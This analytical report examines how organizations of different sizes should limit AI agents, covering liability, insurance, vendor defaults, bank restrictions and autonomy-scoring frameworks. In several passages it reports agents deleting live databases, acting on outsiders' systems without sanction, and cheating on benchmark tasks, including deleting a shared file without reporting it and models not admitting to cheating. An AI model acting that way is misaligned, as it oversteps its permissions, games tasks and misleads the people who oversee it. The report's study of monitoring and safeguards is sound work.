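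Several of the model's assumptions fail for agents, most importantly that a second loss adds nothing to the first. That is reasonable for a destroyed plane or a bankruptcy, but ten duplicate payments cost ten times as much as one. If losses add up, a firm with an unprotected partner has an expected cost of 30 without protection and 29 with it, so it should buy protection, and the outcome in which neither firm protects itself is no longer stable. Lax partners therefore discourage protection mainly against losses that can happen only once, such as ruin or the theft of a firm's whole customer list.

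The model also assumes that protection works perfectly, but reviewers and automated checks miss errors. Suppose protection prevented only 80% of the harm a firm's agents would cause to itself and to its partner. Each firm's expected cost would be about 15 if both paid for protection and 28 if neither did. But each would save by not paying, about 1.3 if the other paid and about 2.6 if it did not, so a firm would no longer have reason to pay even if it expected its partner to.

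Another assumption, that the 9 a firm spends does not protect it from its partner's agents, works in the opposite direction. Most airlines had no time to inspect transferred bags, although El Al did inspect them. But a firm can often restrict what a partner's agent can reach, as the bookkeeper's client does with its separate account. If the 9 also bought that protection, the firm should pay it regardless of what the partner did.

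The firms in the model know *p* and *q* and make a single choice between full protection and none. Real deployers can adjust each agent's limits, and a small firm may need years of records to estimate even its own error rate. The incident catalogs don't provide a value for *q*, so the numbers here illustrate how the incentives work but not how strong they are.

### Are small deployers the main source?

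It is reasonable to suspect that small firms' agents put other organizations at risk. There are many small firms, and many of them have access to larger clients' data or accounts. They often pay more for protection relative to how much they use agents, because part of the cost is fixed. In the model, suppose protection costs a small supplier 12 and its large client 7. The client will protect itself whatever the supplier does. The supplier won't, because it expects to lose only 10 without protection. Going without saves the supplier 2 but raises its client's expected loss by 20.

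The supplier may also lack the reserves to compensate the client, whereas a large supplier could probably cover the same loss in full.

But the known cases in which agents acted on outsiders' systems mostly involve large AI developers. OpenAI's agents did so at Services Australia, Hugging Face and the German wiki. AAP, an Australian news agency, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 unsanctioned actions during tests, and that Anthropic is investigating a further breach. These companies run agents far more often than any small deployer does. If one run in a billion harmed an outsider, a developer with five billion runs would cause five such incidents on average, while a firm with 10,000 runs a year would have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing one that year.

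The record of known incidents may be biased against large developers. OpenAI found the Medicare incident because it reviewed its old runs, and independent researchers investigate OpenAI far more often than they investigate a small accounting firm. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion until it received OpenAI's email. If a small deployer never checks its logs, its agents could intrude on a local clinic's website without the deployer or the clinic ever finding out.

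That is a good reason not to estimate each group's share of the harm from the list of known incidents, but it doesn't show that small firms cause more. The Medicare agent was also an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards and that ordinary deployers could not have used. A small firm using a public model may be less likely to break into a stranger's website but more likely to damage accounts its clients have given it access to.

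Nobody has the figures needed to compare the total harm from separate failures with the harm from a fault shared by many agents. Suppose 20,000 small deployers each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing someone else a $50,000 loss. The expected total is $1 million a year, spread over about 20 incidents. Now suppose one vendor supplies all 20,000, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes every agent misdirect $5,000 of its clients' money. The expected total is still $1 million a year, but it comes as a single $100 million loss about once a century. If the vendor's risk were 5%, the shared fault would cost five times as much on average as all the separate failures combined.

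The available evidence therefore doesn't support treating small deployers as the main danger, but it gives little reason to exempt them either. The number of outsiders an agent can affect, and how much each could lose, is a better guide to how tightly to limit it than the deployer's headcount. By that measure, the four-person bookkeeping firm with access to 150 clients' accounts needs tighter limits than a 2,000-person manufacturer whose agent can only reorder office supplies.

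Small deployers can also affect how much damage a vendor's fault does. The $100 million loss in the example requires both a faulty update and 20,000 deployers that let their agents send up to $5,000 without approval. If each had set the limit at $500, the same update would have cost their clients $10 million.

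## What can restrain a deployer that does not bear the full loss?

The four-person bookkeeping firm with $50,000 in reserves could misdirect $750,000 of its clients' money in a day and never repay most of it, so its owner has less to lose from a careless payment limit than the clients do. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment against a firm is worth no more than the firm can pay. Liability, insurance, vendors' default settings and the rules of the organizations that agents deal with might each make such a deployer more careful.

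### Why a firm that can't pay takes too little care

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it would do only $30,000 of harm, because the victim bears the other $70,000. People with few assets may therefore take up activities that do more harm than good, and may spend too little on making them safe.

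Both can happen with agents. Take the earlier example of an action worth $5, with one error in 10,000 and a loss of $100,000 per error, but suppose an outsider bears the loss. The expected harm is still $10 per action. A firm that is liable but has only $40,000 expects to pay $4 per action. An unreviewed action is therefore worth +$1 to the firm and −$5 to society, meaning the firm and its victims together. If the firm can't afford to review the action, it will let the agent act alone when it should withhold the action. Any firm with less than $50,000 would do the same.

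Now suppose the action is worth $12, and the firm can review it for $3.50 and catch 80% of errors. Review prevents $8 of expected harm, but the firm would have paid only $3.20 of that, so it skips the review.

| Choice | Value to the firm | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| $5 action, unreviewed | +$1.00 | −$5.00 |
| $12 action, unreviewed | +$8.00 | +$2.00 |
| $12 action, reviewed | +$7.70 | +$6.50 |

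These figures leave out what the owner loses if the business closes. If bankruptcy also cost the owner $60,000 in future earnings, the owner would stand to lose the full $100,000 and would have reason to take as much care as is best for society. The problem is therefore worst for deployers with little money and few future earnings to lose, such as a startup that is about to run out of cash.

A large firm can also be judgment-proof if the harm it could do exceeds its assets. Shavell notes that spoiled food or a drug with side effects could exhaust the holdings of even large enterprises. In the earlier example, a full day of wrong actions at the large firm cost $2 billion. If that firm had $800 million in assets, it could pay for only 40% of the harm, the same share as the small firm with $40,000. A large group can also limit its losses by running its agent through a subsidiary that owns very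 little.

### Liability

Liability can't deter anyone until the law settles who is responsible for an agent's actions. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, the victim might blame the deployer, the vendor, the model's developer or the person who gave the agent a password. In October 2026, Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorizes, as Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Officials also believe the law may need clarifying. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys expect AI-authorized payments to test consumer protection laws and lead to litigation.

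For now, the deployer seems the most likely to pay for an agent's errors. An opinion article in American Banker says that courts are placing liability on the deploying organization, while vendors' contracts cap their own liability at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $200 a month for a payments agent could recover at most $2,400 from the vendor after a $100,000 error, even if the vendor's faulty update caused it.

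The legal standard also affects how much care a firm takes. Under strict liability, a deployer pays for any harm its agent causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell finds that negligence gives a firm with few assets a stronger incentive to take care, because reasonable care removes its liability, while under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. If a court counted review as reasonable care for the $12 action, the firm would gain $8.50 with review and $8 without it, so it would review the action.

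That result depends on whether care takes money or only effort. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) shows that strict liability produces more care when care costs money. Shavell's main model treats care as effort that does not reduce the firm's assets, but reviewing an agent's payments mostly costs wages, so MacMinn's version may be closer to a deployer's situation. Negligence also requires a court to decide what counts as care, for example whether it was reasonable for a clerk with a complete record of approvals to have approved a payment every two seconds.

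Courts or legislatures could also extend liability to a party with more money, such as the agent's vendor. Shavell argues that this reduces risk if that party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A vendor with thousands of customers may meet both conditions when it ships a faulty update, but it has much less control over a customer who raises a payment limit from $500 to $50,000. Making the vendor pay for the resulting losses would raise prices for careful customers and give the careless one little reason to change.

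Liability costs a small firm almost nothing until something goes wrong, so of the four remedies it burdens a careful firm least. It is also the weakest against a careless firm with no money. There is little evidence of how well it works for agents. American Banker cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but use of the technology also grew enormously, and the number of lawsuits doesn't show whether deployers became more careful.

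### Insurance

An insurer can pay victims when the deployer can't, and its premium can make the deployer pay for expected harm in advance. Suppose the firm with $40,000 takes 5,000 actions a year without review. The actions are worth $5 each, or $25,000 in total, but cause an average of $50,000 in harm. A premium equal to the expected cost of claims would be $50,000, so an insured firm would stop taking these actions without review.

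If the firm could review each action for $2, the reviews would cost $10,000 a year and expected claims would fall to $10,000. An insurer that could confirm the reviews would lower the premium to match, and the safe choice would then earn the firm $5,000 a year.

But a firm with few assets has little reason to buy such a policy. For $100,000 of cover, 60% of the premium would pay for losses the firm could not have paid itself. Shavell finds that firms whose assets are far below the harm they might do will go without insurance, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

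Compulsory insurance can backfire if the insurer can't see how careful the firm is. Without insurance, the firm would choose the $2 review because it cuts the firm's own expected loss by $3.20. With full cover and a fixed premium, the firm pays nothing extra for an error, so it can save $10,000 a year by dropping the reviews. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds more generally that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't.

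Insurers can verify some controls on agents much more easily than others. A bank can confirm that an account has a daily limit of $2,000, and a hosting company can confirm that a key can't delete data. It is harder to tell whether a clerk reads each payment before approving it. An insurer would therefore do better to base its premiums on limits built into software than on a customer's promise to supervise.

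Insurers may be moving away from covering these losses by default. American Banker reports that since January 1, 2026, insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to commercial general liability policies, which many businesses buy to cover claims by outsiders. The exclusions are optional, so two firms with otherwise similar policies may have different cover. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched specialist policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims arising from an AI tool's errors. A deployer still has to check whether a policy covers actions an agent takes, such as a mistaken transfer, as well as wrong answers from a chatbot.

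A minimum asset requirement would be harsher on small firms than compulsory insurance. A $100,000 minimum would shut out the firm with $40,000 in assets even if each of its actions were worth $12 and caused an average of $10 in harm. With compulsory insurance, the same firm could earn $60,000 a year, pay a $50,000 premium and continue operating, but only if an insurer would sell it a policy at a price close to expected claims. An insurer with little data on agents may charge much more.

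### Vendors' default settings

A vendor can prevent some harm without knowing how much money its customers have. After the PocketOS and Replit losses, both hosting vendors made changes that apply to customers automatically.

On May 1, 2026, a week after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that its 48-hour delay on deletions would also cover requests sent by software. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delayed the deletion of backups because the agent's command had made PocketOS's backups appear to be gone too.

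The change reached very small customers. In the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon, a customer on Railway's hobby plan, complained that deletions weren't working. The deletions had worked, but the volumes were in their 48-hour waiting period, and Railway had emailed a link to restore them. The customer got this protection without setting anything up.

Railway has done less about the other cause of the loss, a key with far more access than its task required. Abdelwahab says the company will review how it presents the choice of keys, so that customers can see how much access each gives. Railway also offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived credentials and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. But an agent that finds an old, broad key on a laptop could still use it, as PocketOS's agent did.

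SFist (2025) reported that Replit began separating development and live databases within days of SaaStr's loss. The separation was still in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent can't modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. When a customer publishes a new version of an application, Replit flags database changes that might remove data and waits for approval. Replit can recover a live database for seven days after a customer deletes it by mistake.

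These defaults cost each small customer far less than building the same protection would. But they protect only what the vendor controls. Railway's delay can't recall a payment or an email, and it saves a database only if someone notices the deletion within two days.

Customers can also undo a safe default. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit user found having separate production and development databases annoying and asked how to return to a single one. Other users suggested connecting the live application to the development database, which would give the agent access to live data again. A vendor could make that harder, but some customers might then switch to a less restrictive competitor.

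Vendors sometimes fix a known problem only after a loss is widely publicized. On April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer deleted a volume through the same software interface and asked for the data back. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway knew about the gap but closed it only after Crane's account of losing PocketOS's data spread widely. Bad publicity seems to have influenced the company more than one customer's loss did, and with liability capped at a year's fees, a vendor may have little other reason to hurry.

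### Counterparties that refuse or limit agents

The organizations an agent deals with can also decide what it may do in their systems. This works even if the deployer has no assets, because it prevents the harm instead of making the deployer pay for it afterward. It can also work against criminals, whom courts may never find. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) describes a security research note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organizations.

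In October 2026, large US banks began to restrict agents that their customers use. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said on October 13 that the bank would not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or act on them. Within a week, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab also said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched in September, dozens of times a week.

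Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that most banks still allow or plan to allow read-only access. Mills's sources say that banks have found agents in accounts, that some agents seemed to act beyond their users' instructions, and that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. That last problem is a good reason for a broad block, because a bank that can't tell a customer's agent from a thief's can't safely admit only the customer's.

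There is little evidence of actual harm. The sources are anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the reported detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley also began blocking agents, but told Mills it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

One objection is that these rules also shut out competitors. US checking accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could move idle cash to an account that pays 3.3% or more. On $20,000, the customer would earn $660 a year instead of $20. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings.

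JPMorgan and Schwab are meanwhile building their own tools. JPMorgan's, Smart Cash, would move customers' cash between accounts. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) describes the restrictions as part of a wider contest with cryptocurrency firms for deposits. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the US consumer finance regulator is moving to let banks charge other companies for customers' data. This may make even read-only access more expensive for rivals.

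The security problem can be real even though banks also have an interest in keeping deposits. According to Albu, regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and the lenders told them about the threat to deposits. A fair test is whether a bank holds its own agent to the same limits. If it lets its own agent move cash between institutions without approval but doesn't allow an outside agent with equally good identification and controls to do the same, security can't explain the difference.

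Banks can also limit agents without blocking all their transactions. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers' AI assistants prepare trades, but the customer must approve each one, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Meta is developing a standard with the company Sierra for agents to identify themselves and show that they have the customer's permission. If it works, banks could no longer use the excuse that they can't tell agents apart, and they could allow small transfers between a customer's own accounts while still blocking payments to strangers.

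Beliūnas (2026) argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that customers who share a password with an agent despite a bank's rules may now bear the losses when something goes wrong. That would give them a strong reason to be careful, but one mistake could badly hurt a customer with little saved, who may not have understood the rule.

How far counterparties can limit a deployer's agents depends heavily on bargaining power. JPMorgan can refuse almost any customer's agent, but a small parts supplier may have to accept its largest buyer's purchasing agent or lose the contract. Small deployers are also less able to negotiate exceptions, so a bank's blanket rule could leave a three-person firm with no way to automate payments while a multinational arranges a custom connection.

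### A legal minimum for every size

A legislature could instead require every deployer, however small, to take certain precautions, such as a daily cap on payments that an agent can send without approval. Such a rule works before any harm occurs and doesn't depend on the deployer's assets, and a vendor eager to keep a customer can't waive it.

Shavell identifies two limits to this kind of regulation. The regulator has to know which precautions are worthwhile, and a firm that takes them still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Suppose the law required a $3.50 review of the $5 action. The firm with $40,000 would comply and gain $0.70 per action, but society would lose $0.50, because the errors that reviewers missed would still cost $2 on average. If the firm also had to buy insurance for those errors, it would lose $0.50 per action and stop taking it.

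| Remedy | Effect on a deployer that can't pay | Effect on small firms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Deters only up to its assets | Little cost before a loss | Unsettled responsibility |
| Compulsory insurance | Charges it for expected harm | Premiums, or no cover at all | Insurers may not see how careful it is |
| Vendor defaults | Protect regardless of its assets | Cheap and automatic | Cover only the vendor's own systems |
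| Counterparties' limits | Block harm regardless of its assets | Can shut out useful agents | Can protect incumbents from competition |
| Legal minimum | Requires care regardless of its assets | Fixed cost of complying | Leaves remaining harm unpaid |

The fixed cost of compliance depends on what the law requires. The $50,000 review system in the earlier calculation would add $10 to each of a small firm's 5,000 actions, while a payment cap that took $500 a year to set up and check would add ten cents. A legal minimum for firms of every size should therefore consist of cheap limits rather than departments and reports. Exempting small firms from these limits would save each one little and would leave out many of the deployers that liability can't restrain.

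Enforcement staff would still be scarce. Shavell suggests that a combination of remedies would probably work best because each is imperfect, and here the law could place some requirements on vendors. If it required hosting companies to delay deletions, an agency could test the hosts instead of their thousands of customers, and the customers would have nothing to set up. Payment limits would need more cooperation from deployers. A vendor could set a low default cap, but only the deployer knows whether its usual supplier bill is $300 or $30,000, so the law would have to let deployers raise the cap and hold them responsible for the amount they chose.

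## How can an organization set limits for each agent action?

When a law lets deployers raise a payment cap, they have to decide how high to set it. Three methods published in 2026 set limits based on the possible consequences of an agent's actions. None of them requires the deployer to state how many people it employs or how much money it has, but an organization's size can affect the information it does provide.

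### Capping autonomy at accountability

The two-step procedure from Zheng and colleagues ends with choosing an Allowed Autonomy Level. At level A1, the agent does a single task when a person asks. At A2, it gives advice and people act. At A3, it carries out a whole workflow under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or another way to limit harm. At A4, people set the goal and constraints but no longer supervise the steps. At A5, they set only the policies.

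The organization starts with the highest level of autonomy the agent is capable of and uses its existing risk questionnaire to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organization chooses a lower level. If the risk is too great even at A1, the organization should redesign the system. The level must never require more accountability than the organization is prepared to accept.

ExxonMobil has applied the method to two of its systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could work at A3, but the company limits it to giving advice because nobody can undo a bad equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

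An organization's size can affect what its "accountability" is worth. A large company can accept responsibility for a $1 million error and pay for it. The owner of a bookkeeping firm with $50,000 in reserves may be just as willing to accept responsibility for $750,000 of clients' money, but that is worth little to the clients if the firm can't repay them. A small deployer should therefore set the level by what it could repay. The researchers leave a wider evaluation to future work, including how consistently different teams assign the levels.

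### Limiting total exposure

*AI-GRACE* produces a written "operating envelope" for each agent. The envelope lists the actions the agent may and may not take, those that need approval, and the accounts, tools and counterparties involved. It also sets spending limits, an end date, and the conditions under which the agent must ask for help or lose its permissions.

The envelope covers the agent's combined actions as well as each one separately. A combined limit would have helped the bookkeeping firm whose daily limit of $5,000 per client added up to $750,000. An envelope might instead let the agent pay known suppliers for 90 days, up to $1,000 each and $10,000 a day across all clients. If the owner forgot to renew the envelope, the agent would stop.

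The framework's worked example is a fictional bank whose assistant prepares bill payments for customers to approve. Each approval applies to one payee, amount, currency and date, so if a malicious bill changes the payee afterward, the bank's payment system rejects the transfer. The assistant has no password that would let it bypass this check. If the connection fails after a payment has gone out, the system checks what happened to the first payment before anyone sends another.

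*AI-GRACE* doesn't use size as an input either, but it has the deployer rate each control it needs as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. A small firm whose bank can't enforce a daily total would have to rate that control absent, then change banks or withhold the permission. A large company would have to rate even an excellent monitoring tool "not yet demonstrated" if nobody had tried it on this agent. The framework is a proposal and, according to the paper, "has not been empirically validated".

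### Scoring impact, autonomy and tools

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for financial institutions:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

Here *I* is the agent's potential impact, from 1 to 10. *A* is its autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. *T* is the sum of points for the agent's tools: 0.5 for each tool that only reads internal data, 1 for each that reads outside data, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes and 5 for each that makes irreversible changes. *T* is capped at 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more go in the strictest tier, and those below 15.2 go in the lightest.

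Suppose an invoice agent reads a mailbox and a list of purchase orders and sends bank transfers, which makes *T* 6. If its impact is 9 and nobody reviews routine payments (*A* = 4), it scores 24 and goes in the middle tier. With full autonomy, it would score 29.4 and go in the strictest tier.

An organization's size could affect the result only through the impact score, which a business manager assigns and the chief risk officer countersigns. An impact score of 9 seems reasonable if a $50,000 loss would put the deployer out of business. A large bank might give the same loss a 3, and the same agent would get an overall score of 9.6 and the lightest checks. But the formula's benchmarks give an impact score of 10 to any agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without confirmation, whoever owns it. Careful deployers could interpret the scale differently, and one might count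 only its own losses and leave out its clients'.

The formula also gives too much credit for approval. If a person must approve every action, *A* is 1 and the score can't exceed 14, so the agent falls in the lightest tier even if it wires millions of dollars. The lightest tier requires only checks on the pattern of the agent's outputs, while the strictest also requires tests against planted instructions and at least 500 samples of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so requiring approval is a weak reason to skip those tests. A deployer could reserve the lowest autonomy score for agents whose reviewers have caught most of the errors planted to test them.

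Narayanan and Nagaraj tried the method on 17 invented agents in a simulation that used no real AI model. One agent had 60 read-only tools. A simple sum would have ranked it near the top, but the formula put it in the lightest tier, as they intended. This shows that the arithmetic works as designed, but nobody has yet shown that agents with higher scores cause more harm.

### Three deployers and four actions

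All three methods leave the deployer to judge the consequences, much as the OCC's list of risk factors does for banks. The table below illustrates that judgment for three invented deployers. Other reasonable assumptions would give different limits.

The bookkeeping firm is like the earlier one but has five staff. It has $50,000 in reserves and access to its clients' bank accounts, and only the owner has time to review an agent's work. The hospital supplier has 400 staff, $4 million in reserves and three finance employees who can approve payments, and 25 hospitals depend on its deliveries. The bank has 60,000 staff, billions of dollars in capital and a review team that works day and night.

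| Action | Bookkeeping firm | Hospital supplier | Large bank | Does size change the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | Agent acts alone | Agent acts alone | Agent acts alone | No |
| Refund $50 | Agent acts alone, up to 5 a day | Agent acts alone, up to 60 a day | Agent acts alone, up to 5,000 a day | Only the daily total |
| Pay a new supplier | Owner checks the details, client approves | One finance employee checks, another approves | One team checks, another approves | Only who approves |
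| Delete records | Owner deletes them, not the agent | Agent proposes, a person approves, 30-day delay | Agent proposes, a person approves, 30-day delay | Yes |

An agent can draft an email without approval in an organization of any size, because the draft stays inside the organization and anyone can discard it. Sending the email is a separate action with its own limit.

A wrong $50 refund is hard to get back, but it costs the deployer little and rarely harms anyone else. The danger is that the agent repeats the mistake, so the most important limit is the daily total: $250 at the bookkeeping firm, $3,000 at the supplier and $250,000 at the bank. If the bookkeeper went away for two weeks and the agent made five wrong refunds every working day, the firm would lose $2,500, which it could afford. The bank could survive a much higher daily total, but if it normally makes about 4,000 refunds a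 day, raising the cap would increase the possible loss without helping any customers.

Paying a new supplier needs approval at all three organizations, because the money is hard to recover and the agent has no earlier payments to compare with the new bank details. Suppose the average first invoice is $20,000 and one in 500 would go to a fraudster or a wrong account. An unchecked payment then loses $40 on average, while a ten-minute phone call to the supplier costs about $10 in wages. The call is worthwhile if it catches more than a quarter of the bad payments, and even a small organization can afford it. Size does affect who approves the payment. The bookkeeping firm has nobody to provide a second opinion, so the natural person to ask is the client, who owns the money.

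Deletion is the only action that the larger organizations can allow more freely than the small one. A mistaken deletion could do serious harm at any of the three. The bookkeeping firm could lose clients' tax records, the supplier could lose the batch numbers it needs to warn hospitals about a faulty product, and the bank could lose the history of a disputed account. The supplier and the bank have enough old records to justify a system that holds each deletion for 30 days and keeps backups where the agent can't reach them. The bookkeeper deletes only a few files a year and can do it by hand. This difference would mostly disappear if the firm's software vendor offered the same delay to every customer.

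The number of staff has very little effect on the limits in the table. If the bookkeeping firm hired five more people, its column would change only if one of them could review the agent's work. If the supplier lost its $4 million in a lawsuit, it might have to lower its refund total immediately, even though it still had 400 staff.

### Easing review in stages

A new agent has no track record, so a deployer can start with tight limits and loosen them as evidence accumulates. Utah is doing this in a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions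 after it makes them. Beyond that point, they check a weekly sample.

In the terms used for other agents, Nolla's AI moves from prior approval to review after the fact, and then to spot checks. The move to review after the fact is a significant step because a patient could already be using the wrong cream when a physician notices the mistake, a risk that is easier to accept for acne than for heart disease.

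The conditions concern Nolla's resources rather than its headcount. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to have the technical expertise and money to use the technology responsibly, and a plan to monitor the technology's risks. Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The agreement lasts 12 months. Every party must consent in writing to any change to the safety protocol, so Nolla can't relax the stages on its own.

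Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, has longer stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. TechTarget reports that the AI may not handle controlled substances or start new prescriptions.

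According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. But the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, so the state has begun an independent review. An organization that wants looser limits has the same conflict of interest when it evaluates its own agent. At the bookkeeping firm, an outside accountant's check of 100 of the agent's payments would be more convincing than a check by the owner, who hopes to stop reviewing them.

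### What 100 error-free cases can show

Suppose physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases. If the AI errs with probability *p* in each case, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. So, at 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 3%, which is the rule of three again (3 divided by 100).

An upper bound of 3% could still mean 300 wrong prescriptions in 10,000. An AI that errs in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of handling 100 cases without a mistake. If physicians found one error in the 100 cases, the upper bound would rise to about 4.7%. After 500 cases without an error, the upper bound would fall to 0.6%, or at most 60 wrong prescriptions in 10,000.

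The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch 80%, 100 apparently clean cases show only that the true error rate is below 3.7%. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the bound is about 22%. *AI-GRACE* makes the more general point that a lack of incidents counts as evidence only if the deployer would have noticed any that occurred. Before loosening a limit, a deployer could plant a few known errors among the 100 cases and see how many its reviewers find.

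The number of clean cases needed depends on what an error costs. If reviewing a $50 refund costs $2, review is worthwhile only if more than 4% of refunds are wrong, even if the reviewer catches every error. A hundred clean refunds put the error rate below 3%, so the deployer can stop reviewing every refund. The refund limits in the table make sense only after a trial like this.

If checking a new supplier's $20,000 invoice takes a $10 phone call, the break-even error rate is 1 in 2,000, and demonstrating that rate takes about 6,000 payments without an error. If the bookkeeping firm's clients add 120 suppliers a year, it would need 50 years to reach that number, while a bank that adds 6,000 a year could reach it in one. The bank's size lets it gather evidence sooner, which gives it a better case for eventually loosening this limit, even though its agent is no more accurate than the bookkeeping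 firm's.

Even the bank should be careful with such a record. If fraudsters learned that nobody was calling to check, they would probably send more false invoices, and the past error rate would then be a poor guide. A hundred payments made in one minute are also weaker evidence than a hundred made over a month, because their errors are more likely to be correlated. A deployer can therefore require both a minimum number of cases and a minimum period, such as 100 refunds over at least four weeks.

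### Tightening limits again

Limits should tighten more easily than they loosen. Under *AI-GRACE*, a deployer may narrow or suspend an agent's permissions as a protective measure, but any expansion needs a new decision. Zheng and colleagues let an organization move an agent from A2 to A3 as its ability to undo actions improves, and back if conditions worsen.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a system that automatically compares an agent's recent written reasoning with samples from its approved trial. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system issues a warning and a person reviews the agent's work. If the difference exceeds one and a half times the threshold, or the warning goes unresolved for too long, the system stops the agent. In their simulation, it stopped all seven agents whose reasoning they had altered and none of the other ten. However, the reasoning in the simulation was artificial,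 and they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

They would also stop any agent that relies on one that has failed a test. If the agent that reads invoices started misreading amounts, the agent that pays those invoices would stop too, even if it had a perfect record. A five-person firm can follow this rule without special software by writing down which agents rely on which.

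### Differences between models

An agent's record depends partly on its underlying model. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

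OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Rates also varied among Google's models, so a developer's name is not a reliable guide to how often a model cheats. Two newer ones, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. If these rates held in everyday work, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on about 628 of every 1,000 tasks a small firm gave it. A company would have to give GPT-6.2 Astra 78,500 tasks to get as many cases of cheating.

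Gray Swan tested models, not the organizations that deploy them, so its results don't measure the effect of an organization's size. But there is no obvious reason why a model with the same tools and instructions would cheat more at a five-person firm than at a bank. For this kind of failure, at least, the choice of model can therefore matter more than the size of the organization using it.

The rates probably won't hold in everyday work, because the scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat that many tasks don't. A low rate on one test also doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

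Differences between models explained only 2% of the variation in harm in the ROGUE-AI experiments, which seems to conflict with Gray Swan's results. But ROGUE-AI compared five models that made the reported mistakes at fairly similar rates, while Gray Swan's 20 models range from almost never cheating to cheating in most runs. The two studies also measured different things. A deployer can avoid the models with the worst records, but it still needs to keep its test and live databases separate.

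Many small deployers use a model chosen by their vendor, which may change it without asking them. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent whenever its underlying model changes and repeat the trial before it resumes. That is strict for an agent that only drafts emails. For one that makes refunds, the bookkeeper could ask the vendor for notice of any model change and go back to approving each refund until the new model has handled 100 without an error.
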